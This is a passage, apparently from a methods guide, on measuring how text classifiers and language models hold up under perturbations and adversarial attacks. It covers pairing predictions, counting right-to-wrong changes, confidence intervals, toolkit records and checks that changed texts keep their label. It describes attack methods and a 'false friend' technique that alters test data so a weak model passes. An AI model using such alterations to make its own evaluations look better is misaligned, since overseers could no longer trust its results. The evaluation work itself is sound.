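error under attack = existing error + (1 − existing error) × success rate on originally correct inputs

For the 200 film reviews in TextAttack's documentation, the total error rate under attack is 0.215 + 0.785 × 0.815 = 0.855. Zhang and colleagues' boundary error is the product 0.785 × 0.815, or 64.0%. Tao and colleagues separate it into the share of reviews classified correctly before the attack, 78.5%, and the share of those that the attack overturned, 81.5%. Only the second share measures how well correct answers hold up under attack.

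Leaving out existing errors also has a practical use when studying how perturbations cause mistakes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) follows each input's path step by step during an attack. It keeps only inputs that the model gets right at the start, because inputs it already gets wrong can look "trivially stable" and skew the statistics.

Counting only the answers that go from right to wrong can show what neither the success rate nor the fall in accuracy shows. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* tests a classifier that sorts medical articles by type, such as randomized trial or case report. In the hardest test, the researchers replaced every disease, drug and similar term they had identified with a different one of the same kind, then randomly deleted, inserted or swapped words. They counted labels instead of articles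 because an article can have several correct labels. The classifier dropped 25.41% of the correct labels it had given the original articles.

The classifier found 65.8% of the correct labels in the original articles and 51.3% in the changed ones, a fall of 14.5 percentage points. It dropped 25.41% of the correct labels it had originally found, which alone would have lowered the figure by 16.7 points, so it must have gained about 2.2 points from correct labels that it found only after the change. The success rate omits these gains and any wrong labels that the classifier added.

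Changes from wrong to right can themselves be a problem. Tao and colleagues mainly study a "false friend", someone who alters test data so that a bad model passes. One of their image classifiers, trained on data with mostly wrong labels, was right on 9.8% of unaltered test images and 100% of altered ones. A right-to-wrong count would include none of those corrections, so the account of existing errors should record how many there were and what happened to each.

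### Running the two tests and joining the results

For a fixed perturbation, the procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze everything except the text: the model version, its settings and, for a language model, the prompt. *Fragile Reasoning* uses one prompt throughout and has the model always pick the most likely next word, which removes deliberate randomness from the answers. When Tran perturbs multiple-choice questions, the answer options stay identical down to the byte.
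2. Give each text an identifier. Run the classifier on every original and save the identifier, the correct label and the predicted label.
3. Apply the perturbation to every text, including those the classifier got wrong, and save the changed text under the same identifier.
4. Run the frozen classifier on the changed texts and save its predictions in the same form.
5. Join the two sets of results by identifier. Check that each identifier occurs exactly once on each side.
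6. Count the four outcomes, and list the right-to-wrong texts with both versions and both predictions.

Before the join, the tester has to decide what to do with texts that the perturbation doesn't change. A rule that rewrites "$5" as "5 dollars" does nothing to a text without numbers, and counting that text as a success for the classifier would make the perturbation look milder than it is. The tester can leave such texts out of both the original and changed sets and report how many there were. The same goes for unusable pairs. *Fragile Reasoning* discarded any pair in which the change had made the problem ambiguous, which left 677 pairs.

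A search attack begins with the same two steps. The tester then attacks only the texts that the classifier labelled correctly and, for each one, saves the outcome, the final text and the number of times the attack ran the classifier. Existing errors stay in the file, marked as not attacked. Ideally, the tester also reruns the frozen classifier, outside the attack software, on the saved text from each successful attack to confirm that the classifier mislabels it.

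The limits on the search also have to be the same for every model. Morris and colleagues advise against comparing published attacks in their original form, because each uses its own constraints on acceptable changes. An attack may have a higher success rate only because its constraints are looser.

Without matching each text's results before and after the change, we can find only a range for the number of answers that went from right to wrong. For example, if a classifier gets 157 of 200 texts right before the change and 140 after it, that number could be anywhere from 17 to 60.

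Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, work out the range within each class, which can narrow it. Suppose that half of the 200 texts are positive reviews and half are negative, with these results:

| | Right before | Right after | Possible right-to-wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positive reviews | 97 | 60 | 37 to 40 |
| 100 negative reviews | 60 | 80 | 0 to 20 |
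| All 200 | 157 | 140 | 37 to 60 |

The totals by class show that the perturbation turned at least 37 right answers wrong, while the overall totals show only that it turned at least 17 wrong. A tester can calculate this minimum from a published table of results by class. If the individual predictions are available, the tester can get the exact number by matching each input's predictions before and after the perturbation.

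### What to record for each text

The identifier and the labels are enough to fill the two-by-two table. With a few more fields, someone else can repeat the test or use the same results to answer a different question.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Identifier of the text, and of its source if several texts share one | Joining the results and calculating intervals |
| Correct label and both predicted labels | Sorting texts into the four outcomes |
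| Both confidence scores | Finding answers that stayed right but became less certain |
| Exact original and changed texts | Rerunning the classifier and checking the label |
| Name, settings, seed and order of the perturbations | Making the same changes again |
| Constraints, limit on runs, runs used and outcome of a search | Comparing attacks on equal terms |
| Model version, prompt and settings | Repeating the predictions |

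The seed is not always enough to recover a changed text. Tran checked 63 perturbations that use no language model, and each gave identical output over 20 repeats with each of five seeds. Another 16 use a language model to rewrite the text and can give a different result each time. The order also matters when a tester combines perturbations. Capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", but merging them first gives "Helloworld".

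Confidence scores matter if a system acts on a prediction only when its confidence is high enough. Wei and colleagues give an example that carries over to text. Suppose a system accepts predictions with at least 80% confidence and sends the rest to a person. It labels text A correctly with 90% confidence and text B correctly with 60%. After a perturbation, one answer is right with 60% confidence and the other is wrong with 80%. Whichever text is now wrong, the counts are the same, with one answer staying right and one going from right to wrong. But if A is now wrong, the system accepts a wrong answer for A instead of a right one, and B still goes to a person. If B is now wrong, the system accepts that wrong answer and sends A to a person, even though its answer for A is still right.

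Per-text records can also help a tester decide what to test next. Wei and colleagues wanted to find images that classifiers would mislabel when photographed from a screen. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked the images it had labelled correctly by the average probability it gave the correct label under artificial corruptions. Under mild conditions, testing the riskiest 20% of images found 67% of the failures on average, compared with 58% when they ranked images by confidence on the originals alone. The ranking became less useful when they reassigned the scores among images of the same class, so the benefit depended on knowing which result belonged to which image. Testers of text classifiers could similarly use quick typo tests to choose texts for a slower search attack, though the experiment covered only images.

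### Combining several versions of one text

A tester who makes several changed versions of each text has to decide how many wrong answers count as a failure. For example, the classifier might label the original correctly but get two of the five changed versions wrong.

- Under the "any" rule, the text is a failure, because at least one version produced an error.
- Under the "all" rule, it is not, because three versions did not.
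- Under the "average" rule, it contributes two-fifths of a failure.

The "any" rule suits an attacker who can try several versions and keep the one that works. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses it for an attack with three random starting points per input, and none of the 10,000 inputs kept a correct label through all three. The average suits ordinary typos, where a user sends one version that nobody chose for its effect. The "all" rule finds texts on which the classifier fails in every perturbed version, which are good candidates for a closer look.

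Under the "any" rule, the failure rate rises sharply with the number of versions. If each version had an independent 10% chance of producing an error, the rule would count 10% of texts as failures with one version each and 57% with eight. Models are comparable under this rule only if the tester uses the same number of versions of each text for all of them. Under the "all" rule, extra versions lower the failure rate, since each one gives the classifier another chance to be right.

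When some texts have more changed versions than others, the error rate can depend on how the results are averaged. Suppose the classifier gets the only changed version of one text wrong and all nine changed versions of another right. Pooling the versions gives an error rate of 10%, while averaging within each text and then across texts gives 50%. The second method weights each original text equally, which is usually better if the test is meant to describe texts rather than versions.

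### How precise the success rate is

The attack on the film reviews succeeded on 128 of 157 originally correct texts. Another 200 reviews would have given a somewhat different rate. A Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate, meaning the rate over all the reviews of this kind that the classifier labels correctly. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of attacked texts and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it runs between

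[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 128/157, the 95% interval is 74.7% to 86.8%. If a tester repeated the test many times with fresh reviews, about 95% of the intervals would contain the underlying rate. Here *n* is 157, not 200, because the 43 skipped reviews give no information about how often right answers survive. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that a stronger attack would succeed more often.

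The more familiar formula, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives nearly the same answer here, but it is unreliable for extreme results in small samples. For example, Gidatkar and colleagues' attack on RoBERTa failed on all seven texts it tried. The familiar formula gives an interval of 0% to 0% for the attack's success rate, which shows no uncertainty despite the small sample, whereas the Wilson interval is 0% to 35%.

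Both formulas assume that the texts are independent. That assumption fails when several reviews discuss the same film, when a tester generates many questions from one template, or when the sample includes ten versions of the same text. If the classifier's answer on one text in such a group is fragile, its answers on the others probably are too, so each adds less information than an unrelated text would.

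One remedy is to combine the results so that each source counts once. Another is a bootstrap by source, which draws whole sources at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, recalculates the rate, and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval. The biomedical study gives bootstrap intervals for its other scores, from 1,000 resamples of its test set of 33,205 articles, but not for its success rates. Drawing whole articles would suit those rates because it keeps each article's labels together.

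A rough calculation shows how much a shared source can matter. Suppose the 157 reviews covered just 40 films, about 3.9 reviews each, and results for the same film had a correlation of 0.3. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (3.9 − 1) × 0.3, or about 1.9, so the reviews would give about as much information as 84 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 72% to 88%. This correction assumes the sources are roughly equal in size, so a bootstrap is safer when they differ greatly.

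### When the less accurate model looks more robust

Meng and colleagues calculate success rates only over texts the model originally classified correctly, so existing errors don't count as successful attacks. Differences in clean accuracy can still distort comparisons between models, because each model is tested only on the texts it classified correctly, and a more accurate model may face a harder test.

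Suppose there are 700 easy texts and 300 hard ones, and the same attack targets two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy texts right before | 700 of 700 | 700 of 700 |
| Hard texts right before | 200 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Easy texts, right to wrong | 70 | 105 |
| Hard texts, right to wrong | 100 | none to lose |
| Success rate on the model's own right answers | 170/900 = 18.9% | 105/700 = 15.0% |
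| Success rate on the 700 texts both got right | 70/700 = 10.0% | 105/700 = 15.0% |

On the 700 texts that both models labelled correctly, the attack overturns 10% of A's answers and 15% of B's. Yet B looks more robust by the usual success rate. A's overall rate is higher only because A also labelled 200 hard texts correctly, and the attack overturns half of those answers. B had labelled those texts wrongly before the attack, so they don't count towards its rate.

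Dividing by all 1,000 texts makes the comparison worse, with 17.0% for A and 10.5% for B. *Fragile Reasoning* calculates its rates this way. The 305 failures that the researchers later tried to repair in Mistral-7B are 45.1% of all 677 problem pairs. A model that solved fewer of the original problems would have had fewer correct answers to lose and could have had a lower failure rate for that reason alone.

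The remedy is to compare models on the original texts that both got right. This needs per-text results from both models, because two success rates do not show how many texts both got right. The tester can then count how many of these texts only A got wrong after the change, only B got wrong, both got wrong and neither got wrong. The tester can use the first two counts in McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

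In the example, the shared texts are all easy, so they can't show how well B's answers would hold up on hard texts if B learned to label those correctly. The set of shared texts also depends on which models the tester compares. If five models each labelled 80% of texts correctly and made their errors independently, all five would be right on only about a third of the texts. Adding a weak sixth model would shrink the set further and change every model's rate. A report should therefore give the number of shared texts and, for each model, both its rate on those texts and its rate on all the texts it labelled correctly.

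Sometimes the direction of the bias is clear enough to draw a conclusion without the shared comparison. The biomedical researchers retrained their classifier to rely less on the topics of articles. The new version found more of the correct labels in the original articles (69.1% against 65.8%), yet dropped a smaller share of them after the articles were changed (19.94% against 25.41%). If the extra labels were harder than average, they would have raised that share, so they would not explain the improvement.

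Another version found 67.7% of the labels and dropped 25.31%, which looks like no improvement. But if it found every label that the first classifier had found, and dropped half of the additional ones, its drop rate on the shared labels would be 24.6%, a small improvement that is not visible in the published rates.

Reporting all four counts from the two-by-two table also prevents mistakes about a single model. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tests robot policies on household tasks, with 80 matched attempts under normal and altered conditions. When the researchers changed the camera angle slightly, four attempts went from success to failure and four from failure to success, so the success rate did not change. When they blurred the image heavily, 59 went from success to failure and none from failure to success. They warn against treating failure-to-success cases as evidence that a perturbation improves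 robustness, since these cases show only that an outcome changed.

Published summaries often leave out the counts needed to support their conclusions. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) compares two language models that each changed about 19.5% of their answers under one kind of perturbation. Accuracy fell by 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.0 points for GPT-4.1-Nano, and the study concludes that GPT-4.1-Nano changed more of its correct answers. That may be true, but these figures don't establish it. Depending on how many answers went from wrong to right, the share that went from right to wrong could be anywhere from 6.0% to about 12.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 8.0% to about 13.8% for GPT-4.1-Nano. These ranges overlap, but the per-text results would show which model changed more correct answers.

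### What current toolkits keep

TextAttack sorts the result for each text into one of four categories: successful, failed, skipped or maximized. In an ordinary attack on a classifier, the successful results are the right-to-wrong changes, the failed results are the texts that stayed right, and the skipped results are the existing errors. The documentation describes a maximized result in the same words as a successful one. Every successful result includes the classifier's output for both the original and the changed text, so the two outputs are already paired.

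For each prediction, TextAttack stores the text, the classifier's raw output, the predicted label, the correct label, whether the attack reached its goal, the score that guided the search and the number of runs. None of these fields is an identifier. TextAttack can also attack the texts in shuffled order, so row numbers are not a safe substitute. A tester can match results from two models by the original text if no text occurs twice.

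TextAttack saves these results to a spreadsheet file only if the user asks it to. By default, the file marks altered words with double brackets, which were not in the text the classifier saw. The plain style leaves the brackets out, so it is the better choice for texts that will be run again. A separate option saves a summary, which is not enough for a comparison on shared texts. TextAttack can also send both outputs for each text to Weights & Biases, an online service for tracking experiments.

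Three settings control how many texts the run includes. Normally the user sets a total that includes skipped texts, as in the run on 200 film reviews. With the option `attack_n`, the software continues until it has attacked that many texts, not counting skipped ones. At a clean accuracy of 78.5%, it would need about 255 reviews to attack 200. A third setting stops the run after a chosen number of successful attacks. Such a run always ends on a success, which slightly raises the success rate, so this setting is better for collecting examples than for measuring robustness.

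For fixed perturbations, TextAttack's `augment` command reads a file of texts and writes a file of changed versions. In the documentation's example, each changed version keeps the label of its original. By default, the command makes two versions of each text and includes the originals in the output, so a tester needs an identifier column to match each version to its original and should check that the column is still in the output. The tester then runs the classifier on the originals and the changed versions and joins the predictions by identifier.

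Tran's tool, perturber, leaves even more to the tester. It doesn't run a classifier, calculate scores or store anything between calls, so the tester's own code has to produce all the records in the procedure. But its catalogue includes a control that returns each text unchanged, which the tester can run through all six steps before using a real perturbation. If the model always gives the same answer for the same text, it should classify each text correctly both times or incorrectly both times. Any other outcome points to a mistake in the join or the settings.

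## The case for counting every changed answer

A tester can count right-to-wrong changes only for texts with known correct labels, and most texts have none. A company that sorts customer emails by topic might have a million emails but correct labels for only two thousand. It can still run its classifier on every email twice, once as written and once with a typo, and count how often the predicted topic changes. On this view, each change is a failure because a stable classifier should give equivalent texts the same answer.

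A label-preserving perturbation changes a text without changing its correct label. If a classifier's answer changes under such a perturbation, at least one of the two answers is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. So if the answer changes for 10% of texts, the error rates on the original and changed texts must add up to at least 10%.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. A tester who doesn't know the square of a large number can still check that the program gives the same square for the number and its negative. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives an equivalent for text, in which replacing a word with a synonym should not change the predicted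 sentiment.

### Invariance tests in CheckList

The best-known version for language is the invariance test in CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced along with software for it. An invariance test applies a label-preserving perturbation and expects the prediction to stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues ran several on unlabelled tweets to airlines, using three commercial sentiment services and two research models trained on film reviews. The failure rates, in percent, date from 2019 and 2020 and say little about current systems:

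| Perturbation | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

The true flip rates may be higher, because a flip counted as a failure only if the predicted probability also moved by more than 0.1. For the two research models, a probability of "positive" between 1/3 and 2/3 counted as neutral, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.64 would flip the label from positive to neutral but still pass the test. Ignoring such small changes helps a developer who is looking for serious bugs, but anyone who publishes a flip rate should state the threshold.

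In another of the tests, the models had to decide whether two questions were duplicates, and the perturbation swapped the order of the questions. Order doesn't affect whether two questions are duplicates, so the correct label certainly stayed the same. BERT changed its answer for 4.4% of pairs and RoBERTa for 2.2%, so each model was wrong at least once on every pair where its answer changed.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% failed. In one case, GPT-4 had to say whether one sentence followed from another. It correctly answered "neutral", meaning that the first sentence neither implied nor ruled out the second, but changed its answer to "entailment" when the input was paraphrased. The test detected the change without a label,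 but a person had to establish that the first answer was correct.

Cho and colleagues also found that testing against correct labels detects more faults, as expected, because a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes an invariance test. When they checked 937 of the failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from limits of the method, such as perturbations that change a text's meaning.

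### Three things to compare the new answer with

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions of a successful attack by what the prediction for the changed text is compared with. Let *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*) be the predictions for the original and changed texts, and *y* and *y′* the correct labels of those texts.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | The new prediction differs from |
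|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) | the old prediction |
| Corrupted instance | *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* | the original's correct label |
| Error region | *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y′* | the changed text's correct label |

Counting every changed answer uses the prediction-change definition. Counting every wrong answer under attack uses the corrupted-instance definition. Counting only changes from right to wrong adds the requirement that the classifier was correct on the original input, *f*(*x*) = *y*.

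The three definitions agree when the perturbation preserves the label (*y′* = *y*) and the model was right at first (*f*(*x*) = *y*). If the label is preserved, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions compare the new prediction with the same label. If the model was also right at first, its old prediction is that label too, so comparing the new prediction with the old one gives the same result. The definitions can therefore disagree only about existing errors and perturbations that change the correct label.

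When the assumptions fail, the disagreement can be complete. In the artificial example from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 paper, the correct label alternates between narrow strips of numbers, and an attacker can move any number into the next strip. The share of numbers on which an attack succeeds is:

| Classifier | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the pattern | 1 | 1 | 0 |
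| Always answers "positive" | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The constant classifier is perfect when robustness is measured by prediction change, and the accurate one is as bad as possible. Measuring by error region reverses the ranking, because the accurate classifier is right wherever the attacker moves a number, while the constant one is wrong whenever the number lands in a negative strip.

Diochnos and colleagues show something similar for rules that answer "yes" only if every feature on a list is present. Suppose the learned rule lists 20 features and the true rule only two. On average over random inputs, it takes about ten changes to flip the learned rule's answer, but at most three to reach an input that it gets wrong. The learned rule looks stable because it keeps answering "no" after the correct answer has become "yes".

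Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. But Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that testers usually have no labels for the changed texts. In practice, testers compare the new prediction with the old prediction or with the original label.

### When an existing error flips

Changing an answer that was already wrong can be an improvement. Suppose a classifier with two labels, positive and negative, labels the review "A slow start, but I loved it" negative. A tester misspells "start" as "strat", and the classifier now labels the review positive, which is correct. With only two labels, every wrong answer that changes becomes correct.

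With three labels, it may only move to a different wrong one. The tweet "My flight leaves at six" is neutral, but imagine that a classifier labels it negative. After a typo in "flight", the classifier might label it neutral, which is a correction, or positive, which is still wrong. The three ways of counting failures treat these cases as follows:

| Correct label | Before | After | Right to wrong? | Wrong after? | Flip? |
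|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (two labels) | Negative | Positive | No | No | Yes |
| Neutral (three labels) | Negative | Neutral | No | No | Yes |
| Neutral (three labels) | Negative | Positive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral (three labels) | Negative | Negative | No | Yes | No |

Those who count every flip as a failure accept that the flips in the first two rows are improvements for the user. They count them anyway because a misspelling contains no information about whether the reviewer liked the film. If a typo can correct the classifier's answer, the classifier was not relying only on the meaning of the text, and another typo might undo the correction.

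### Corrections without understanding

Tao and colleagues show that a corrected answer can mean little. They describe a "false friend" that hides a model's errors with hypocritical examples, which are changed inputs that the classifier labels correctly even though it labelled the originals incorrectly. In symbols, *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* and *f*(*x′*) = *y*, with a limit on how far *x′* may be from *x*.

To make these examples, they reversed an ordinary attack on image classifiers by adjusting the pixels to make the correct label more likely instead of less likely. They changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The image classifier ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 94.4% on the original photographs and 100% on the altered ones. A simpler, untrained network went from 8.56% to 99.56%. Because it had learned nothing about the images, its new correct answers came entirely from the perturbations.

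Tao and colleagues also split the share of inputs that an attacker can flip into two parts:

share that can flip = (1 − *e*) × *s* + *e* × *t*

Here *e* is the existing error rate, *s* is the attack success rate on originally correct inputs, and *t* is the share of existing errors whose predicted label an attacker can change. With two labels, any such change corrects the error. With more labels, some errors may change only to another wrong label, so *t* can be larger than the share an attacker can correct.

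Training a model to resist every kind of flip can therefore protect it against both attacks that cause errors and attacks that hide them. Tao and colleagues compared two training methods on the same photographs, which were altered to help the model answer correctly. The alterations raised the accuracy of a model trained to give correct answers on attacked images from 84.1% to 96.9%, hiding about 81% of its errors. They raised the accuracy of a model trained with a penalty for any change in its output from 81.1% to 95.2%, hiding about 75%. The second method also did better on two of the three other image collections.

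These rates do not carry over to text. An image attack can make tiny adjustments to thousands of pixels, but a text attack has to change whole letters or words. Tao and colleagues also used the correct label to choose each alteration, whereas ordinary typos do not depend on the label. Still, a text version of the attack is easy to design. A search could start from existing errors and keep the misspellings that raise the correct label's score.

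### Stable accuracy with changing answers

Tran's test with easily confused words gives direct evidence that harmless-looking changes to text correct some errors while causing others. Around fifty answers changed on each model, although net accuracy stayed almost the same. Tran used a separate language model to check whether the example edits kept the meaning. Because the questions have more than two options, some answers may have changed from one wrong option to another, so fewer than 25 on each model may have been new errors.

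Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found the same pattern in eight language models with a different perturbation. They placed a passage of invented words, about 21,000 characters long, before each question. They had each model answer each question 20 times without a passage and 20 times with one of ten such passages, then compared the share of right answers. Their instability score is the average absolute change in that share per question, corrected for the variation between repeat runs.

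| Model and question set | Accuracy without the passage | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average fall in the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but its share of right answers fell by almost 20 percentage points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite seems to benefit from meaningless text when judged by accuracy alone, yet it has the highest instability in the study.

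The passage tended to have a larger effect on questions that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others. But this inconsistency hardly predicted whether the model would do better or worse. Corrections and new errors thus seem to arise partly from the same instability in the model's answers, which supports counting both.

The passage introduced a different mix of errors from the one it removed, though. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, calculation mistakes made up about 62% of the errors introduced and 37% of those removed. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also report the worst-affected tenth separately because instability alone does not show whether a change did harm.

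### A model that is consistently wrong

The main objection to counting flips is that a model can get a perfect score by always giving the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues reject the prediction-change definition for their own measure because a trivial network that "always make[s] the same incorrect prediction" satisfies it. The cyberbullying detector that gave every Polish tweet the same label would have had a flip rate of zero.

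Real results can come close to this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1 had an instability of 1.0 points, one of the lowest scores in *The Illusion of Robustness*. Its accuracy was 3.8%, so it had few right answers to lose. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang therefore recommend reading instability together with accuracy.

A classifier that always predicts the same label has a consistency of 100%, where consistency is the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same when the input is changed. The usual reply to this problem is to report accuracy beside consistency, because such a classifier has poor accuracy on any set with reasonably balanced labels. A model can also do well on both measures. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the eight models tested, 50.0%, with an instability of 2.4, while Grok 4.20 had an accuracy of 19.5%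 and an instability of 4.7.

Consistency and accuracy together can still miss a fault. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT to keep its answer when synonyms replaced words in a pair of sentences. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36.6% to 10.6%, while accuracy barely changed, from 84.0% to 83.8%. They also replaced single words with antonyms, which usually changes the correct answer, and looked for cases where BERT kept its old one. The success rate of that attack rose from 57.5% to 63.3%, so part of the gain in consistency came from ignoring differences that should have changed the answer.

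CheckList includes tests for this problem. A directional test changes the input in a way that should change the answer in a known way. For example, if a tester changes a name in only one of two duplicate questions, the questions should no longer be duplicates. BERT failed this test on 35.1% of pairs. It failed on 11.8% when the tester made the same change in both questions, which should leave the answer the same. Another type of test uses simple sentences with known labels, which would expose a classifier that always gives the same answer.

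### Recovering the direction of the changes

With two labels, a tester who knows the accuracy before and after a perturbation and the number of flips can work out how many changes went in each direction. With *b* right-to-wrong and *c* wrong-to-right changes, the number of right answers falls by *b* − *c* and the number of flips is *b* + *c*. *TIVS* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses the same two relations. Solving them gives

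*b* = (flips + fall) / 2 and *c* = (flips − fall) / 2

If a classifier labels 157 of 200 reviews correctly before a typo is added and 140 after, with 37 flips, then *b* (right to wrong) and *c* (wrong to right) add up to 37 and differ by 17, so *b* = 27 and *c* = 10. With only the two accuracies, *b* could be anywhere from 17 to 60.

With three or more labels, some of the 37 flips may be changes from one wrong label to another, so the same figures only show that *c* is between 0 and 10 and that *b*, which is always 17 higher, is between 17 and 27. Wei and colleagues note that one more count, such as the number of wrong answers that changed to a different wrong answer, is enough to determine both values.

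Even without labels, the flip rate gives an upper limit on the share of predictions that went from right to wrong. If 3% of a company's emails flip, at most 3% went from right to wrong. To find the exact number, the company needs to label only the emails that flipped, because if the perturbation preserves the true label, an email whose predicted topic stayed the same cannot have gone from right to wrong. For 10,000 emails, that means reading 300. Labelling a random sample of the other 9,700 would then give an estimate of the existing errors that never flipped.

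## Whether the changed text still deserves the original label

A right-to-wrong change is a failure only if the original label is still correct for the changed text. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) collects 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers. Two of them changed the sentence "the acting is amateurish", which a classifier had correctly labelled negative. One misspelled the last word as "aateurish", and the classifier switched to positive. That is a real failure because the sentence still criticizes the acting. The other replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic", and the classifier again switched to positive. Positive is now correct, but the test scores it as an error because it compares the new answer with the original label.

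The opposite mistake is also possible. If the classifier had kept its negative label for "the acting is enthusiastic", the test would have scored a wrong answer as right. Diochnos and colleagues recommend comparing each new answer with the changed text's own correct label. This avoids both mistakes, but someone has to determine that label first.

### What older audits found

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether two synonym attacks preserved the meaning of film and business reviews, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler's changes and 2.70 for those of Alzantot and colleagues' attack, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's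 prediction changed from positive to negative, and a human reader might well label the changed text negative too.

The researchers then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. The success rate against BERT fell by more than 70 percentage points on every task:

| Task | Success rate before | Success rate after | Meaning score before | Meaning score after |
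|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The grammar checker contributed little to the fall in the success rate. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the rate was 10.6%. It would have been 11.6% without the grammar checker and 52.9% without the stricter threshold for word similarity.

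The stricter thresholds also rule out many changes that alter a review's meaning slightly but not its sentiment, such as replacing "romantic" with "sappy" in a review full of praise. A fall of 76 points therefore does not mean that the correct label changed for 76% of the reviews.

Asthana and colleagues had five paid workers rate each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5 for sentiment or abusiveness, without telling them the original label. For most texts, the label counted as preserved if the median rating was on the original label's side of 3. The label was preserved in 48.3% to 52.4% of cases on three sentiment datasets and in 80.7% to 81.3% on three abuse datasets. All of these texts came from successful attacks on texts the classifier had originally labeled correctly, so a standard test would have counted them all as right-to-wrong changes.

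The sentiment figures probably overstate the problem. A median rating of exactly 3 counted as a lost label for any text that was originally positive or negative. The workers also did not rate the unaltered texts, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with the original labels. The results for DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, suggest that they often would have. A misspelling rarely reverses an opinion, yet 58% of the short film reviews that DeepWordBug altered kept their label.

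*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) did include unaltered texts. Raters' average scores for unchanged IMDB reviews correlated closely with the original labels (0.89). When TextFooler fooled the classifier, the reviews kept their original sentiment in 93% of cases, compared with 41% for the same attack on the same collection of reviews in *TCAB*. Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an average rating of exactly 3, which explains some of the gap. The two studies also used different raters and attacked different classifiers. Their results differ too much for a tester to rely on a rate from another study.

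Automatic similarity scores are a poor substitute for an audit. Herel and colleagues used a widely used sentence encoder, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, to compare "This movie is so good" with versions that replaced "good" with "bad" or "tasty". The "bad" version scored 0.90 for similarity and the "tasty" version scored 0.89, so any threshold that accepts "tasty" also accepts "bad". The researchers traced the problem to the encoder's training, which places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as opposites usually do.

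### A success rate that requires an unchanged label

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) made the label check part of the attack success rate. They fine-tuned 19 models of 60 million to 13 billion parameters and ran five attacks on them, using 100 texts from an entailment task (MNLI) and 100 from a news-topic task (AGNews). They used GPT-4 to determine the correct label of each changed text and estimated its error rate at 10–20%.

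The revised rate is still a share of the originally correct texts, but it counts a success only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The classifier's answer for the changed text differs from the original label.
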